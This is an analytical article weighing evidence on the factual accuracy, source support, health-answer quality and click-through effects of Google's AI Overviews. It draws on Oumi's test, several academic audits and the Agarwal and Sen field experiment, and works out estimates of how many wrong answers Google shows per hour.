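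Even "incorrect" is slightly too strong, because the 27.9% would also include questions the model declined to answer. There were probably few of these, since Epoch AI found that a later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, declined only 2% of the questions when it wasn't told to guess.

The Times reported Google's response that overviews are more accurate than Gemini alone. But it didn't explain that the 28% came from a test without search, so a reader could easily take the figure as Google's admission that its search answers are wrong more than a quarter of the time. The figure isn't evidence for or against Oumi's result.

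Google had cited the same 72.1% as showing "great progress on factual accuracy" in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the post that launched the model. The score was far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at 34.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 29.3%. But every question in SimpleQA Verified comes from SimpleQA, which Google now dismisses as old and unlike real searches. Cleaning up the answers fixed many of the errors but didn't make the questions any newer or more like what people type into Google.

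### Who benefits from which result?

Oumi used the study to advertise its products, but it had little room to influence the accuracy figure because both the questions and the reference answers came from OpenAI. A 9% error rate is also not a very dramatic finding for a company seeking publicity.

Oumi had far more control over the support figures, because it set the standard, supplied the judge model and did the hand check itself. The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the 56% than the 91%.

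Oddly, Google's public statements focus on the accuracy test and don't mention the biggest weakness in the support test, Oumi's assumption that Gemini had read only the highlighted passages. Google knows what text its system gave the model for each overview, and could have shown that some of the supposedly unsupported claims had a source.

The Times, as a publisher, also has a stake in the result. Webb cites a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026, and Xu and colleagues examine how much money overviews cost publishers. The Times doesn't mention this stake in the version of its article that the Miami Herald carried, but it does include Google's objections, the improvement since October and a warning that AI graders make mistakes. And if the newspaper mixed up shares of all answers with shares of correct ones, the mistake made Google look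 a little better, which one wouldn't expect from a paper trying to make the numbers as bad as possible.

OpenAI competes with Google, but it selected questions that its own models got wrong, which gave Google's models no special disadvantage.

Google has the most money at stake and the best data. Its spokesperson told Ortiz that the Gemini models behind AI Overviews "lead the industry in accuracy", but gave no figure for the overviews themselves. In its 2024 post, Google wrote that its tests showed overviews to be about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts long shown above some search results, but it didn't give the accuracy of either. At about the same time, it did publish a much more flattering figure, saying that fewer than one in 7 million searches had produced an overview that broke its content rules. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because an overview can follow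 those rules and still give the wrong date.

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, made a similar complaint to Ortiz. He said Google disputes Oumi's figures but hasn't published comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own. In 2024, The Decoder wrote that neutral parties would have to do a thorough investigation to prove or disprove Google's claims about its overviews.

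## What do other tests of AI search find?

University researchers have since found, like Oumi, that AI Overviews often contain claims that the linked pages don't support. Their estimates range from 11% of claims to about half, largely because each team counts differently. None of them repeated Oumi's accuracy test, so there is no second estimate to compare with its 91%.

### 98,020 claims from trending searches

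Xu and colleagues did the largest check of the links. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the searches trending on Google in the United States and ran them through an automated browser. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. People had typed these searches themselves, so Google's complaint about Oumi's questions doesn't apply, but the searches aren't typical of everyday use either. More than half of the overviews were about sports or entertainment.

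Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, then split each overview into individual claims. An overview about the 2026 NFL draft became 13 claims, including that the event lasts three days and that ABC will broadcast it. Grok compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview linked to and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Grok's verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
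|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The Oscars ceremony will end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| Missing from the pages | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| Contradicted by a page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| Pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

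The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Missing facts were about 2.6 times as common as contradicted ones. The linked pages contradicted the Artemis claim, because they described a flight that loops around the Moon without going into orbit.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two, Grok had rated the claim as better supported than they did. They agreed with all 60 verdicts that a claim was unsupported. Because that sample is small, about 5% of such verdicts could still be wrong, but excessive strictness is clearly less of a worry here than with Oumi's judge.

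Grok was less good at finding the claims. In 100 overviews that the researchers read closely, it extracted 1,379 claims, nearly all properly worded, but missed 273 other facts, or about one in six. The 11% figure doesn't cover the facts it missed.

The manual check also couldn't find support on pages the researchers hadn't downloaded. They skipped Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, which supplied about 14% of the links. Overviews with at least one such link contained 60% of the missing and contradicted claims. If the skipped posts and videos supported all those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%.

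That floor is probably too low, because a Facebook post that agrees with the overview doesn't remove a contradiction on another linked page. Under the study's labels, the claim would move from "contradicted" to "pages disagree" and still count as unsupported. If the skipped pages could make only the missing claims count as supported, the floor would be about 6.7%.

### Differences between topics

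The linked pages supported 94.8% of claims about health and 93.7% of those about politics. The figure was 76.9% for jobs and education, and only 48.2% for climate.

The lowest figures are mostly due to timing. Many of the climate searches were for weather forecasts, which Google's system takes from a live feed. By the time the researchers' program downloaded the weather pages, sometimes days later, the forecast had changed and Grok found a mismatch. Searches about school closures caused a similar problem in the jobs and education category. Without the searches for live information that Xu and colleagues identified, 18 of the 19 categories fall between 85.9% and 94.8%.

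Google says it applies stricter standards to sensitive subjects, which would fit the high scores for health and politics. But the health score is based on only 74 overviews, and a much larger study of health questions had far worse results.

### Supported claims can still be false

We can't tell from this study how many answers were wrong, because a weather forecast could be right when Google displayed it and still get the label "contradicted".

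An overview can also be wrong when a page it links to supports it. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, give an example from December 2025. They searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that was due to take place later that night. The overview said Paul had won. One of the pages it linked to, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said the same, so a checker that read the post would have found support for the answer.

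The 89% in the Washington University study is the share of claims that had support, not an accuracy score, and it is close to Oumi's 91% only by coincidence. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of an overview's sources had little to do with how faithfully the overview followed them, so linking to better websites would not be enough to get rid of unsupported claims.

### Why 11% and 33% are closer than they look

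Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported, three times the share in the larger Washington University study. But the two studies found similar shares of overviews fully supported, at least 39% in Oumi's and 41.9% (3,141 of 7,491) in Washington University's.

The explanation is that longer overviews have more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each of an overview's *n* claims independently has a probability *p* of being supported, the probability that all of them are supported is *p*^*n*. Xu and colleagues found about 13 claims per overview, each with an 89% chance of support, and 0.89^13 is about 22%. For Oumi's three claims at 67%, the result is about 30%.

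Both observed shares are higher than the formula predicts, which suggests that errors cluster, with several in some overviews and none in many others. Differences in the overviews' length account for part of the gap. If half of the overviews in the Washington University study had 6 claims and half had 20, the formula would give about 30% instead of 22%, still well short of the observed 41.9%.

There is also more direct evidence that unsupported claims cluster in some overviews. In 205 overviews, the linked pages supported fewer than half of the claims. If every overview had 13 claims and unsupported claims occurred independently, only one or two overviews would have fallen below half. Some of the 205 were probably weather forecasts, and others were probably very short, but a reader who finds one unsupported claim has some reason to be warier of the rest of that overview.

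The evidence of clustering is weaker for Oumi's sample. If half of its overviews had one claim and half had five, and errors were independent, about 40% would be fully supported, which is close to what Oumi found.

Length doesn't explain why the rate per claim differs so much. The difference arises partly because Xu and colleagues searched whole pages, and probably also because they counted smaller claims. HallOumi checks whole sentences, so if an overview lists four channels that will show the NFL draft and the page mentions only three of them, the sentence may count as unsupported. Xu and colleagues would count four claims, three of them supported.

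The questions also differed. Many pages cover a trending news story, but only one or two may give the founding date of a small Colombian town. Neither team has run the other's method on its own overviews, so how much each of these differences matters is unknown.

### Half the support on health questions

Agnoli and colleagues asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026, and 96% produced an overview. The questions came from HealthBench, which OpenAI built from realistic conversations about health. HallOumi found support for 47% of the statements it could check. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, the researchers estimated that 57% were supported, with a 95% range from 45% to 69%.

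That is far from the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues found for health. The two teams used different judge models, and the HealthBench questions are longer and harder than trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues also accepted support only from the pages Google had attached to each statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted it from any page linked in the overview. A statement whose supporting link appears beside a different sentence would therefore pass only Xu and colleagues' test.

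Another 21% of all the statements were factual claims with no link, and these aren't counted in either the 47% or the 57%. Among overviews on the lowest-risk questions, 6.4% had no sources at all, compared with 17.6% on the highest-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies. Part of that gap comes from the long, chatbot-style questions in HealthBench. Among short questions, the shares were 4.3% and 7.5%.

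Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that only 50% of overviews about Covid came with references, compared with 92% of those on other subjects.

### What doctors wanted the answers to contain

HealthBench can also be used to grade the answers themselves. For each question, doctors had listed what a good answer should include and which mistakes it should avoid, with each item worth a number of points. GPT-4.1 did the grading. In a test on 3,000 other responses, it agreed with doctors slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

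The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Omissions caused 89% of the lost accuracy points and wrong statements only 11%, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the content was false. The doctors also wrote the lists with chatbot responses in mind, which are longer than overviews.

For 2,065 overviews, doctors had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, such as advice to get a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. More worryingly, 22% of these overviews contained at least one of the claims doctors had named for them.

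When GPT-4.1 was asked only whether an overview contained anything incorrect, 93% of the overviews passed. Where the doctors had listed specific mistakes, more than a quarter of the overviews that passed contained at least one of them. A grader can evidently miss many mistakes when it isn't given specific ones to check for.

Overviews with better-supported statements did no better on the doctors' lists, and those without any sources did about as well as the rest. Oumi's data show at least some connection between support and accuracy, since unsupported claims were more common in the wrong answers. But overviews lose points on the doctors' lists mostly for omissions, and a link to a source can't show readers that the overview left out a warning.

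### Baby care, and the warnings that weren't there

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. It compared overviews with featured snippets, the short extracts that sometimes appeared on the same page. Both appeared for 322 questions, and they were inconsistent with each other in about a third of those cases.

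The researchers defined inconsistency broadly. Only 1.8% of the pairs flatly contradicted each other, for example by calling the same thing safe and unsafe. Another 18.7% gave different numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, and 11.8% differed in some other way, such as how serious they made a risk sound. The study didn't establish which of the two was right, so the one-third figure is not an error rate for either.

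Hu and colleagues also found 157 overviews in the code of results pages that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the displayed ones, and they agreed with the featured snippet less than half as often. So Google's system holds back some of its weaker answers, which probably makes it look better in tests of displayed overviews, such as Oumi's.

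Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the featured snippets advised the reader to consult a medical professional, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. Overviews did better on questions about emergencies, where Agnoli and colleagues found that 95% told people to seek care with the right urgency.

The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. Grossman and colleagues cite a Guardian investigation that found dangerously inaccurate answers about health. Gregory's Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* accused Google of playing down its warnings that medical answers may be wrong. Google has said that overviews tell people when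 to seek expert advice.

Reporters look for bad cases, so their findings can't establish an error rate. But the findings do show how an error can affect a patient, which an average over thousands of questions does not.

### Are the sources better than ordinary results?

Xu and colleagues compared sources using website credibility scores that combine several sets of ratings. The scores run from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.00, The New York Times at 0.86 and Facebook at 0.41. Websites linked in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of results.

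But that first page had about 32 links on average, and half led to social media and video sites. People mostly use the first few results, and the overviews' advantage disappears when they are compared with only those. The scores for overviews in this table vary slightly because each row includes only searches where both the overview and the results compared with it had rated websites.

| Ordinary results included | Overview links | Ordinary results |
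|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

This may help to explain why Aral and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They ran about 11,400 searches, repeated them for 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, and found that AI answers cited fewer highly credible sources than ordinary results did. Their ratings covered only about a fifth of the websites. When Xu and colleagues tried ratings from the same organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, overviews still scored higher than the full first page, so the choice of ratings probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Aral and colleagues seem to have compared overviews with only the ranked results, leaving out the many other links that Google puts on the page.

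Agnoli and colleagues compared the sources in health overviews with the top five search results. The overviews' sources were slightly worse on four of six measures of quality, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A smaller share of the overviews' links went to the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service, and a larger share went to commercial publishers such as WebMD. Together, these studies suggest that an overview's sources are about as credible as the results people are most likely to click, or slightly less so.

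However, overviews often cite websites that don't appear on the first page of results. In the Washington University study, these made up 29.8% of the cited websites. They scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites that did appear, and only 3% of the links to them led to social media or video platforms. Google runs several related searches for one question, which may be how the system finds them.

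Studies disagree on whether AI Overviews cite government sources more often than standard results do. In searches from March 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that government websites made up 6% of the links in AI summaries and 2% of those in standard results. Grossman and colleagues, using data from December 2025, found that overviews were less likely than standard results to cite government and educational institutions. Google may have changed the system in between, or the two sets of searches may have been too different to compare.

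### Would ordinary search have given better answers?

None of these studies can show whether people get more accurate answers with an overview than without one. They compare the sources of overviews with those of ordinary results, or one text on the page with another. To test this, a study would give people the same questions with and without an overview and grade their answers.

Aral and colleagues describe two relevant experiments, though with a different AI search tool from Google's. People using the tool took half as long as people using a traditional search engine. They were about as accurate when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Whether AI search helps people overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong, which will differ between Google's overviews and the tool in the experiments.

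Ordinary search results are more stable than AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 searches twice at the same moment. Of all the sources from the two runs, 78% appeared in both for ordinary results, 66% for overviews and 46% for Gemini used as a chatbot with search. Small changes in a search's wording, such as "what's" for "what is", also affected overviews more than ordinary results. When Xu and colleagues got an overview for the same search on two different days, the two texts were identical in fewer than one case in a thousand.

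### How do overviews compare with other AI systems?

Few tests have put the same questions to overviews and to another AI system with search. Grossman and colleagues did this with Gemini, giving 11,500 questions to both systems and to ordinary Google Search. On average, overviews and Gemini shared only 11% of their combined sources, even though Google makes both. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* covers a German study of more than 4,600 searches. That study also included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and found large differences in how the systems choose sources.

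Overviews were also much more likely to take sides. On controversial questions, such as whether armies should use robots, 33% of Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 6% of Gemini's answers. Overviews also reinforce some conspiracy theories, according to Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, 2026).

These results don't show which system is right more often. Agnoli and colleagues note that overviews scored slightly higher for accuracy than the chatbots in OpenAI's original HealthBench results, and lower than the best of them for completeness, but those chatbots were much older models. DeepSeek's 96.8% on SimpleQA isn't directly comparable with Oumi's 91% for AI Overviews either, because DeepSeek's score covers the whole question set and Oumi's covers only part of it.

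The nearest comparison for how well sources support AI answers is a 2025 audit that Aral and colleagues cite, which checked the medical references given by AI models with web access. Even for one of the best systems, sources failed to support about 30% of the claims, and nearly half of the responses lacked full support. These numbers are similar to Oumi's, which suggests that the problem isn't unique to Google. But the two tests used different questions and standards of support, so their results can't be used to rank the systems.

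The best-known test of AI search from that period, by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, is now mainly of historical interest. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave eight AI search tools 200 excerpts from news articles and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools included ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, but not AI Overviews.

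According to Aral and colleagues, the tools gave incorrect sources 60% of the time, and the worst, a version of Grok, did so 94% of the time. The tools rarely declined to answer, and some invented web addresses. The researchers used only excerpts for which ordinary Google Search listed the original article in its first three results, so Google Search would have had a perfect score by design. The test measured how well the tools traced quotations, which is a different task from answering questions, and the companies have changed their models a great deal since.

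| Study | Questions | Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches | March–April 2026 | Claims that the linked pages don't support | 11.0% of claims; 41.9% of overviews fully supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | September 2026 | Cited statements supported by the attached pages | About 57% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 2,065 of the same questions | September 2026 | Overviews with a false or harmful claim that doctors had listed | 22% |
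| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 on pregnancy and baby care | April 2025 | Inconsistency with the featured snippet | About a third of 322 pairs |
| Aral and colleagues | About 11,400 searches, repeated across 243 countries | 2024 and 2025 | Credibility of cited websites | Lower than for ordinary results |
| Grossman and colleagues | 100 searches, each run twice | Published 2026 | Share of sources that appeared both times | Overviews 66%, ordinary results 78%, Gemini 46% |
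| Columbia Journalism Review | 200 news excerpts, eight AI tools | March 2025 | Failure to identify the source article | 60% |

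## How many wrong answers does Google give in an hour?

The Times used Oumi's results and Google's volume of more than five trillion searches a year to estimate that AI Overviews give "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* reproduces the passage.

That could be right, but only if overviews appear on a large share of searches and are wrong nearly as often as in Oumi's test. The claim of "millions an hour" holds under much weaker assumptions.

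### The arithmetic

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. The Times described the overviews as accurate about nine times in ten, so about 57 million answers an hour would be wrong. TechSpot wrote that users could see "more than 57 million inaccurate answers each hour". With the 9% error rate that Oumi measured in February, the total is 51 million an hour, or about 860,000 a minute. This is consistent with the Times's phrase "hundreds of thousands of inaccuracies every minute".

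The total would reach 57 million only if every Google search produced an overview, and many don't. Ortiz says this makes the totals hard to pin down. The Times may have allowed for it, since "tens of millions" could also mean 20 or 30 million, but the passage mentions only the number of searches and the accuracy rate.

A fuller estimate multiplies three numbers:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × trigger rate × error rate

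The trigger rate is the share of searches for which Google shows an overview. If it is 50% and 9% of overviews are wrong, Google gives about 26 million wrong answers an hour (571 million searches × 0.5 × 0.09).

### Where the five trillion comes from

The number of searches is the best known of the three, though it is old. In a post for advertisers, *AI, personalization and the future of shopping*, the head of Google's ads and commerce business wrote that Google already saw "more than 5 trillion searches" a year (Srinivasan, 2025). A footnote cites internal data from January 2025. The post doesn't define a search, so it is unclear whether the total includes searches made with a phone's camera or those run by programs like Oumi's.

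Google rarely updates this figure. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* puts the total at 1.2 trillion for 2012 to 2015. From 2016 the best available figure was "at least 2 trillion", because Google said only that it handled "trillions" and confirmed that this meant two or more. Since two trillion was a minimum, the jump to five trillion doesn't reliably show how much searches grew. The article also gives a figure of 5.9 trillion from Rand Fishkin, a search marketing analyst, which would raise all the totals here by 18%.

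There doesn't seem to be a newer official total. In February 2026, Google's guide for marketers, *The Rise of the Super-Empowered Consumer* (2026), still gave "over 5 trillion" and cited the January 2025 data. In October, Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), but he gave neither the growth rate nor the number of searches (Abu-Fadel, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*, 2026).

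The number of searches is probably higher by now. If it grew by 10% a year, it would reach about six trillion after two years, which would raise the estimates by a fifth. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the other two numbers.

### How often does an overview appear?

Measurements from 2026 found AI Overviews in anywhere from 14% to nearly half of searches. Xu and colleagues found the lowest rate, 13.7%, for trending searches. AI Overviews appeared in 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, which implies that only about 8% of the searches were questions.

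That makes 13.7% a doubtful figure for Google Search as a whole, where people may ask more questions. But even if a quarter of all searches were questions, the same two rates would give an average of only 23%. The figure may also be low because trending searches are about the day's news, and Google says it holds overviews back on fast-changing topics.

A better figure comes from people's own searches. For the field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their Google searches and whether each one produced an overview. Between 7 January and 10 February 2026, about 42% of the searches did.

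This measurement was taken close to Oumi's second round, and it counts every search separately, as the formula requires, so a thousand participants looking up the weather count as a thousand searches. But the participants all used desktop computers, and Agarwal and Sen excluded anyone who had visited Google fewer than ten times in the previous 20 days. Google's five trillion searches presumably include those made on phones, by light users and in the rest of the world, and overviews may be more or less common in those searches.

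The share of Google searches that trigger an AI Overview has also been rising. Pew Research Center found AI summaries on 18% of searches in March 2025. By July 2026, the data companies Similarweb and Semrush put the share at about 43% and 48%, respectively, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Chandler's TechRepublic article from that April, *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (2026), had assumed 50%, which now looks like a reasonable guess.

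Even when AI Overviews become more accurate, the number of wrong answers can stay the same if Google shows overviews more often. The error rate fell from 15% in October to 9% in February, which would have cut the number of wrong answers by 40% if nothing else had changed. A rise in the share of searches that show an overview from 25% to 42% over the same months would have brought the number back to about where it started.

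### Keywords are not searches

Many published trigger rates come from companies that sell tools for getting websites to rank higher on Google. These companies keep long lists of keywords (words or phrases people might search for) and report how many produce an overview. These rates usually count each keyword once, no matter how many people type it.

Suppose a list has ten keywords. Six are detailed questions, each searched 100 times a month, and Google shows an overview for all of them. The other four are names of popular websites, each searched 10,000 times a month, and Google shows no overview for them. Google then shows an overview for 60% of the keywords but only 1.5% of the searches (600 of 40,600). If the popular keywords produced overviews and the rare ones didn't, the percentage of keywords would instead be lower than the percentage of searches.

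The companies' results also fluctuate. In a study of more than 10 million keywords, Semrush found overviews for 6.49% in January 2025, nearly 25% in July and 15.69% in November. Two months later, Agarwal and Sen's participants got them for 42% of their searches. Overviews may have become more common over the winter, but Semrush was also counting keywords, while Agarwal and Sen were counting searches.

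Estimates of how often overviews appear vary most for brand-name searches. The tracking company DemandSphere found overviews for 26% of the brand-name keywords it followed on 1 September 2026, 90% on 27 September and 82% on 29 September, according to Search Engine Journal. Another company, Ahrefs, recorded a smaller rise for brand names in the US, from 61.3% in July to 73.3% in September.

None of these percentages can be used directly in the formula. But brand names are among the most common Google searches, so if overviews now appear for most of them, the overall trigger rate could be well above 42%. Many of the extra overviews would matter little, since a person who types the name of a bank usually just wants its website.

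### Millions or tens of millions?

The error rate is the least reliable of the three numbers. Oumi's 9% comes from obscure questions and may not apply to everyday searches. It also has the same problem as a keyword list, because Oumi counted each question once, while the hourly total depends on how many people see each answer. One wrong overview on a popular subject could reach more people than all the wrong ones in Oumi's test combined, though overviews are probably wrong less often on popular subjects.

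The table shows the totals at a 9% error rate and five trillion searches a year. The last column gives the error rate at which the total would fall to one million an hour.

| Trigger rate | Source | Wrong answers an hour | A day | A year | Error rate for 1 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending searches | 7 million | 169 million | 62 billion | 1.28% |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, US desktop users | 22 million | 518 million | 189 billion | 0.42% |
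| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 26 million | 616 million | 225 billion | 0.35% |
| 100% | An overview on every search | 51 million | 1.2 billion | 450 billion | 0.18% |

The hourly total would be below a million only if the overviews were very accurate. About 98.7% of them would have to be right at the lowest trigger rate, and 99.6% at a trigger rate of 42%. Google has published nothing to show that overviews are that accurate on average, with news, health and obscure dates included, though they may well be on simple questions such as the capital of Australia. Strictly, "millions" means at least two million, which would double the error rates in the last column but hardly change the conclusion.

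The Times's figure of "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour depends on how often overviews appear and how often they are wrong. If they appear on only 13.7% of searches, even 10 million wrong answers an hour would require an error rate of about 13%, which is higher than Oumi found in February. If they appear on 42% of searches, an error rate of about 4% would produce 10 million and 8% would produce 20 million. So the Times's statement holds if Agarwal and Sen's 42% is roughly right for the whole world and everyday overviews are nearly as error-prone as those in the test. If everyday overviews were wrong only 2% of the time, the total would be about 5 million an hour, even with overviews on 42% of searches.

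That makes "tens of millions" plausible but unproven. For the figure of 57 million to be right, overviews would have to appear in a larger share of searches than researchers have measured across searches in general, or be wrong far more often in everyday use than in Oumi's test.

### Shown, read and believed

Google reports 2.5 billion monthly users. If 42% of searches trigger an overview, the average user would see about 70 overviews a month, and at a 9% error rate about six of them would be wrong. If only 13.7% of searches trigger one, the average user would see about 23 a month, and about two would be wrong.

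The hourly total covers every wrong answer Google shows, including those that go unread because the person wanted a website further down the page. Some readers know the answer is wrong, and others believe it but come to no harm, as with a wrong founding date for a Colombian town. Nobody has measured how many of the wrong answers do harm. David Bader, the data scientist who criticised Google for not publishing its own accuracy figures, described the total to Ortiz as "misinformation operating at industrial scale". That is a fair description of how much Google may be putting out, but the total doesn't measure how many people are misled.

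The total also doesn't count overviews that gave the requested fact correctly but got other details wrong, or correct answers whose linked pages didn't support them.

### How the number changed in retelling

Press reports both raised and lowered the estimate. TechSpot's figure of 57 million is more precise than the evidence allows. Chandler wrote that overviews produce hundreds of millions of wrong answers a day "according to an analysis" by Oumi, but that total depends on an assumption Chandler's article made about the trigger rate. The same article says Google may produce "up to 225 billion" false summaries a year, but the number would be higher if the trigger rate were higher.

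Other outlets mixed up the units. A headline in King of Computer Media's *Don’t Trust It Blindly! The New York Times Tests Google AI Overview* (2026) puts the number of wrong answers at hundreds of thousands per hour. The Times gave that figure per minute, so the headline is too low by a factor of 60. Search Engine Land warned of millions of inaccurate answers a day in its subheading but tens of millions an hour in its text.

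OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, also gives a figure of millions a day, roughly a hundredth of the estimate that assumes a 42% trigger rate. It describes 9% to 15% of answers as "factually incorrect or unsupported", but those percentages cover only the incorrect answers. The summary is labelled "AI generated".

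Popular Science's *Study* gives the number of wrong answers an hour as millions in its headline and tens of millions in its text. It also puts Google's yearly searches at over four trillion in one place and over five trillion in another. It reports that the overviews were "correct and reputably sourced" nine times out of ten. Oumi's results match the "correct" part but not the "reputably sourced" part, because more than half of the correct answers had links that did not fully support them.

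The Decoder wrote that Google's scale "still means millions of wrong answers every hour", which is the version that the evidence supports best.

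## Do readers check the answers?

Most readers don't click through to check the answers. In a field experiment in early 2026, nearly three in four searches that produced an AI Overview ended without a click to any website other than an advertiser's. People opened links inside the overviews only two or three times per 100 of these searches.

Google's small print tells readers to double-check, and experts quoted by the Times also advised comparing sources. Readers can catch a wrong date this way in a minute or two. Those who don't check will catch it only if they already know better or happen to notice something that contradicts it.

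### Hiding overviews from some people

Agarwal and Sen's experiment is the best evidence on how overviews affect clicks, because it randomly determined who saw them. Their browser extension assigned 1,065 people to three groups. It left Google Search unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

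More than 95% of the people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen (2026) had hoped for about 1,500 participants, according to their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. But they had also calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

The table compares searches for which Google produced an overview. The June figures come from PPC Land's report on the revised paper.

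| Version of the paper | Measure | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Clicks to websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| April 2026 | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| June 2026 | Clicks to websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| June 2026 | Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

Overviews cut clicks by 38% in the April version and 39.8% in the June version. The two groups behaved alike on searches without an overview, as they should have if the overviews caused the difference. After two weeks the researchers swapped the groups, and the pattern reversed.

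The overviews reduced clicks mostly in searches for information, where a wrong answer can mislead someone. The effect was larger among older people. Hiding the overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search for people over 37, compared with 0.18 for younger people.

Even when the extension hid the overviews, 54% of these searches ended without a visit to a website, so overviews don't explain all of the missing clicks. Ordinary results also show short extracts, and many people evidently read no further.

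### Were people happier with overviews?

At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate Google Search out of five for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. People with and without overviews gave nearly identical average ratings, around 4 on all three questions. These ratings offer little evidence that fewer clicks meant better search, as they could if overviews save people time.

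The survey could detect a big change, since the people sent to AI Mode gave ratings about a point lower, but it may have missed a small one. Agarwal said in Seufert's podcast interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might not remember slight gains in convenience after two weeks.

The ratings also can't show whether overviews left people better informed, because someone who got a wrong date and never found out would have had no reason to be less satisfied.

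### Google's "bounce clicks"

Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, says overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and quickly returns to the search results. She says people who want to read at length still click. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* points out that Reid made versions of this argument in August 2025, October 2025 and April 2026 without giving supporting data.

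The revised paper tested the claim. If overviews had removed mainly quick visits, the remaining visits should have been longer, but Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports no measurable difference. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Time spent on the websites was also about the same.

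These numbers make Google's explanation unlikely. Without overviews, people made 0.62 clicks per search, and 18% of those, or about 0.11 per search, were very short visits. Overviews removed 0.25 clicks per search, more than twice that amount. Reid may define a bounce more broadly, but Google would have to publish its own data to show that.

Even if Reid were right, readers could still use bounce clicks to check facts. For example, a person might open a museum's website, see what year the museum opened and go straight back to Google.

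### Clicks on the links inside an overview

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found even fewer clicks on an overview's own links. It used browsing data from March 2025 shared by 900 American adults. They clicked a link in the overview on 1% of their visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to search pages without an overview.

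Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. It does have weaknesses. Pew determined which searches had summaries by rerunning them in April, when Google's results may have changed, and it recorded only the first three links in each summary. The 8% and 15% figures also come from different searches, and people may be less likely to click after the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids that last problem and also found a large drop in clicks.

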